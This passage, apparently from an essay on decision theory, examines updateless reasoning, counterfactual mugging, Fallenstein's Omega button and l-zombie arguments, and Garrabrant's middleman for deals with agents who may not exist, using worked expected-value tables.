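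A third participant distinguished two reasons for making such deals. Someone who wants insurance is trying to avoid a bad actual outcome, so they prefer partners who turn out to exist. Someone who wants the best average outcome can also deal with partners who only had a chance of existing, which gives them more partners to choose from, and cautious partners may offer very good terms. But that average is calculated using the prior, and Armstrong asks why an agent that already exists should use it.

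### A button from Omega

In 2010, Benja (Benya) Fallenstein held a view much like Armstrong's, concluding that one should refuse to pay in a variant of the counterfactual mugging. In this variant, Omega tossed its coin a million years ago and would have turned the sky green if the coin had landed the other way. Everyone has always seen a blue sky, so nobody has ever had an incentive to become someone who pays. By 2014 Fallenstein had changed position, partly because of cases in which a choice affects whether the person making it exists.

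In one of these, Omega put you and some friends into suspension in 2014 and wakes you in 2100. It hands you a button and says it will torture all of you if you press it. If you don't, you can all live more or less normal lives. Omega explains that either humanity came safely through the arrival of superhuman AI and Omega predicted that you would press the button, or humanity wiped itself out and Omega predicted that you would not. In any other case, Omega would still have woken you but would not have given you the button. When a reader objected to the torture, Fallenstein agreed that losing a dollar would have made the point just as well.

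Fallenstein assumes that survival and extinction are equally likely, that Omega has a small chance of being wrong, and that humanity's survival matters far more than the torture. For example, Omega could be wrong 1% of the time, with survival having a utility of 1,000 and the torture a utility of −1.

| Humanity | Omega's prediction | Prior weight | Policy of pressing | Policy of not pressing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
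| Survives | Right | 0.495 | Button, 999 | No button, 1,000 |
| Survives | Wrong | 0.005 | No button, 1,000 | Button, 1,000 |
| Dies out | Right | 0.495 | No button, 0 | Button, 0 |
| Dies out | Wrong | 0.005 | Button, −1 | No button, 0 |

An updateless agent adds up all four rows. Pressing is worth 499.5 and not pressing is worth 500, so it leaves the button alone.

A naive Bayesian considers only the rows in which it has the button, and rescales their weights to add up to one. If it presses, humanity has almost certainly survived, and the expected value is

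(0.495 × 999 − 0.005 × 1) / 0.5 = 989.

If it doesn't press, humanity has almost certainly died out, and the expected value is (0.005 × 1,000) / 0.5 = 10. So it presses as if the button could save the world, but humanity's fate in each row is the same whichever policy the agent follows. Pressing affects only who receives the button and whether anyone gets hurt.

One reader thought pressing was correct if taking one box is correct in Newcomb's problem. Another asked in reply which policy the agent should adopt before the story begins. A policy of taking one box causes Omega to put money in the box, but a policy of pressing doesn't make humanity more likely to survive.

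### Updating as indifference

Fallenstein then considered whether this version of updating was at fault, and not updating in general. "Pseudo-Bayesian decision theory" keeps the prior weights but sets the utility of a world to zero if the observer making the decision does not consciously exist there. It ranks policies by

Σ P(w) × E(w, π) × U(w, π),

where E(w, π) is 1 if that observer exists in world w under policy π, and 0 otherwise. The naive Bayesian divides this sum by Σ P(w) × E(w, π), the total weight of the worlds in which the observer exists. If the agent's policy doesn't affect where the observer exists, the divisor is the same for every policy and both theories recommend the same choice.

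An agent that updates can therefore be described as not caring about worlds in which it does not exist as the observer making the choice, rather than as treating some worlds as ruled out. This complicates Dai's argument that the caring reading fits UDT especially well, because concern can explain why an agent acts as if it had updated as well as why its weights stay fixed.

Fallenstein rejects the pseudo-Bayesian theory. The theory still recommends pressing the button, by 494.5 to 5, because the divisor is 0.5 for both policies. Its recommendations also depend on where zero is set on the utility scale. Suppose Omega creates an agent only if it predicts that the agent will press a certain button, and suppose the world is worth 5 whether or not the agent exists. The theory values pressing at 5 and not pressing at 0. Subtracting 10 from every utility normally doesn't affect a choice, but here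 it reverses the recommendation, because the value of pressing falls to −5 while not pressing stays at 0.

The commenter drnickbone had proposed a similar idea under Fallenstein's *SUDT a toy decision theory for updateless anthropics*, which sets out a simple version of UDT. Someone who cares only about how things go in worlds he inhabits will refuse Omega's request in the counterfactual mugging, even if he follows UDT. The commenter suggested that UDT might need a rule against selfish utilities. Fallenstein replied that a decision theory shouldn't tell an agent what to value, and that someone with those preferences should refuse. But Fallenstein doubted that people have them, because they would have to be indifferent even to a version of themselves that was identical until five seconds ago and then didn't receive the button.

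Dai asked about intermediate positions, such as caring less, but still somewhat, about worlds in which one does not exist as a conscious observer. Let k be the agent's concern for such a world as a fraction of its concern for its own. If the mugging offered a prize of $101 for a payment of $100, a fully updateless agent (k = 1) would pay, but an agent with k below about 0.99 would not. With Nesov's prize of $10,000, an agent would pay if k were above 0.01.

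Leaving the button unpressed requires much more concern for worlds where the agent has no button. With the figures in the table, pressing is worth 494.5 + 5k and not pressing is worth 5 + 495k, so the agent presses unless k is above about 0.999. An agent that cares half as much about worlds where it has no button (k = 0.5) values pressing at 497 and not pressing at 252.5. An agent with reduced concern can therefore still pay Omega when the prize is large, but it will press the button unless the reduction is very small.

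Dai also suggested dividing the utility function into a part about other people, which would be updateless, and a part about oneself, which would change with observation. This works better. Humanity's survival adds 500 to the value of both policies, so the agent holding the button has only its own pain to consider and doesn't press. It would refuse to pay Omega if it wanted the money for itself, but might pay if it meant to give the money away.

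The division also fits a difference that Dai noticed between people and UDT agents. If a UDT agent is copied, both copies care about the first copy to the same degree, whereas each copy of a typical selfish person would care more about itself. Another commenter asked how the original could coherently want this, since it should want both copies to care about whatever it cares about now. Dai was not sure whether selfishness was a mistake, and so was no longer sure that UDT handles the mugging correctly.

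### Observers in programs that nobody runs

Fallenstein's other reason for paying in the blue-sky case concerns "l-zombies", short for logical philosophical zombies. An l-zombie is a possible human being who is never conscious because nobody runs the computer program that would produce their thoughts. Fallenstein suspects that there are none, because the universe may be large enough to contain every possible human brain, but intends the idea to show how one should reason if there are some.

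An l-zombie's program includes the thought "I have conscious experiences, so I exist". A real person reaches this thought by the same reasoning, so the reasoning alone does not show which of the two someone is. If people could not use their own experience as evidence, those in a small universe would have to conclude that they were almost certainly l-zombies, because most possible people would never exist.

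Fallenstein avoids this conclusion by considering what happens if everyone accepts the thought that they are actual. The l-zombies are then wrong, but nobody experiences their error, and everyone who really has the thought is right. So an agent may believe that it is actual. In most cases it may also act on this belief, because what an l-zombie would do usually has no effect on anything real.

The exception is a case with a predictor. Suppose the coin had landed the other way and Omega had turned the sky green. The people who grew up under a blue sky would then be l-zombies, but Omega could still have predicted what they would do and acted on the prediction. If they would have refused to pay because they took themselves to be actual, real people would have lost the prize. Actual people can't be the only ones who reason this way, so Fallenstein concludes that one should pay even under a blue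 sky.

An agent's choice can then rest on probabilities completely different from its beliefs. In one of Fallenstein's examples, a coin with a one in a thousand chance of landing heads has landed heads. Omega asks the agent whether it should build a friendly AI or destroy humanity. Had the coin landed tails, Omega would have built the AI only if it predicted that the agent would choose destruction. Under the prior, choosing destruction gives humanity a 99.9% chance of getting the AI, so Fallenstein recommends it, and adds that the agent should be deeply sad about the choice. An agent that is conscious and hears the question knows that the coin landed heads and that humanity is about to die, but it still gives heads a weight of 0.001 when it decides.

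An l-zombie can also matter because somebody else reasons as it would. Omega puts a million people in separate rooms and tosses the same coin, which lands heads one time in a thousand. On heads it asks everyone to choose heads or tails, and on tails it asks one person at random. It spares the world only if everyone it asks names the side the coin landed on. Someone who updates on being asked will consider heads about a thousand times as likely as tails. But if they all reason this way and choose heads, they save the world only one time in a thousand, compared with 999 times in a thousand if they all choose tails. When the coin lands tails and Omega picks someone else, the version of you who hears the question is an l-zombie, but the person Omega picked reasons the same way.

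A critic objected that an l-zombie can't do anything unless someone runs it, and then it is no longer an l-zombie. Fallenstein answered that Omega could predict confidently from other evidence, such as what a person has written on a forum. The critic replied that analyzing a program in enough detail amounts to running it. This is plausible, but Omega may not need that much detail. On this point, Armstrong distinguished simulation from prediction. He thinks an agent may have reason to agree to a deal if it might be a simulation, while Fallenstein thinks prediction without simulation is enough.

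Fallenstein's argument also applies to the agent that Omega tells about V′. Suppose V is a desire for gardens, V′ is a desire for towers, and the two people face the same choices as A and B. If the holder of V′ had been born, you would have been an l-zombie. That person could still have worked out what you would do, and built gardens only if you would have built towers. If you don't use your own existence as evidence when you choose, you still give each birth a weight of one half, and the deal is worth 1 garden to you, as it was to A.

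This calculation doesn't require concern for merely possible gardens. You could want gardens only in the actual world and still assign probability one half to the possibility that the actual world is the one without you. Armstrong could answer that you know this possibility is false, and Fallenstein agrees that you may believe so. But Fallenstein replies that a mathematical process makes the decision, and this process is the same in both worlds and has no evidence about which is actual. Someone who regards herself as a particular living person, rather than as a process that might never run, can reject that reply.

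### A middleman who has not seen the coin

Garrabrant found another way to include nonexistent agents in deals, one that doesn't require anyone to ignore evidence. He assumes that agents trade only with partners they think may exist. Suppose Omega flips a coin. On tails it asks the agent for $1, and on heads it pays the agent $1,000 if it predicts that the agent would have paid on tails. Garrabrant treats the agent that has seen tails and the agent that would have seen heads as two separate agents. The coin has landed tails, so the heads agent does not exist, and Omega has not simulated it. The heads agent would like the tails agent to pay, but has nothing to offer it.

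The scenario can also include a middleman who doesn't know how the coin landed and thinks each agent has a 50% chance of existing. Both agents know that he exists, so the heads agent can offer him a reward for representing it, and he can use some of his own money to persuade the tails agent to pay Omega. For example, the heads agent might promise him $100 of its prize, and he might promise the tails agent $2.

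| | If the coin landed tails | If the coin landed heads |
|---|---|---|
| Tails agent | Pays $1, receives $2, gains $1 | Does not exist |
| Heads agent | Does not exist | Receives $1,000, pays $100, gains $900 |
| Middleman | Loses $2 | Gains $100 |

The middleman expects to gain ½ × $100 − ½ × $2 = $49. Each agent profits according to its own beliefs. The tails agent does what the heads agent wanted, even though nobody trades directly with a partner that it knows doesn't exist.

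The coin did land tails, so the middleman loses $2. If he finds this out before he has paid the tails agent, he faces a small counterfactual mugging, because keeping his promise now brings him nothing. The arrangement works if he pays while still uncertain, or if he has bound himself to pay later. Garrabrant mentions a special case in which the middleman is the agent's earlier self, before it learned the result. Bargaining is then easier because all three have the same goals. This is the familiar case of an agent that commits itself before the coin lands.

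In Armstrong's case, the same part could be played by, for example, a parent who doesn't know whether her child will have V or V′. She could promise a child with V some benefit for serving V′, in return for what a child with V′ would do for her. The child with V would be better off accepting. But the benefit comes from a parent who exists, so Armstrong can treat this like his network of enforcers. The promise also helps only if such a parent exists, is uncertain at the right time, and can reason about what both children would do.

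### Whether the concern needs a reason

On the caring reading, the deal can be profitable for you, as the towers were for A. If you care as much about gardens in a world where you were never born as about gardens here, it is never too late to make the deal, because you aren't insuring yourself against an event that didn't happen.

Armstrong's argument therefore fails for an agent that already has such concern, though he never claimed that such an agent would want anything different. His modal realist accepts the deal because she cares about worlds without her and believes they are real. The caring reading requires only that an agent care about such worlds, not that it believe they are real. It gives an agent that lacks this concern no reason to acquire it. If an agent cares only about gardens in the actual world, changing its weights so that it would accept the deal means losing a garden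 by its present standards, so Armstrong is right that it would never want to change its mind. An agent that cares equally about both worlds has just as little reason to start caring only about the actual one, because it would lose the three gardens in the other world.

Someone who refuses to press Fallenstein's button cares about humanity in worlds where she does not exist as the person holding it. This doesn't show that people already have the necessary concern, because while she holds the button she doesn't know whether humanity has survived, and she may simply want things to go well in whichever world is actual. Similarly, people who make wills care about a time when they won't exist, without caring about worlds that are not actual.

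Fallenstein also tried to test this concern by imagining being an l-zombie whose choices could affect the real world, and reported that one would not "completely stop caring" about it. In that test, someone outside the actual world cares about it, whereas the caring reading requires Armstrong's agent, who is inside the actual world, to care about a world outside it. Fallenstein's test doesn't support that kind of concern. It does support the argument from l-zombies, which needs only an agent that cares about the actual world and does not assume, when it chooses, that it is in that world.
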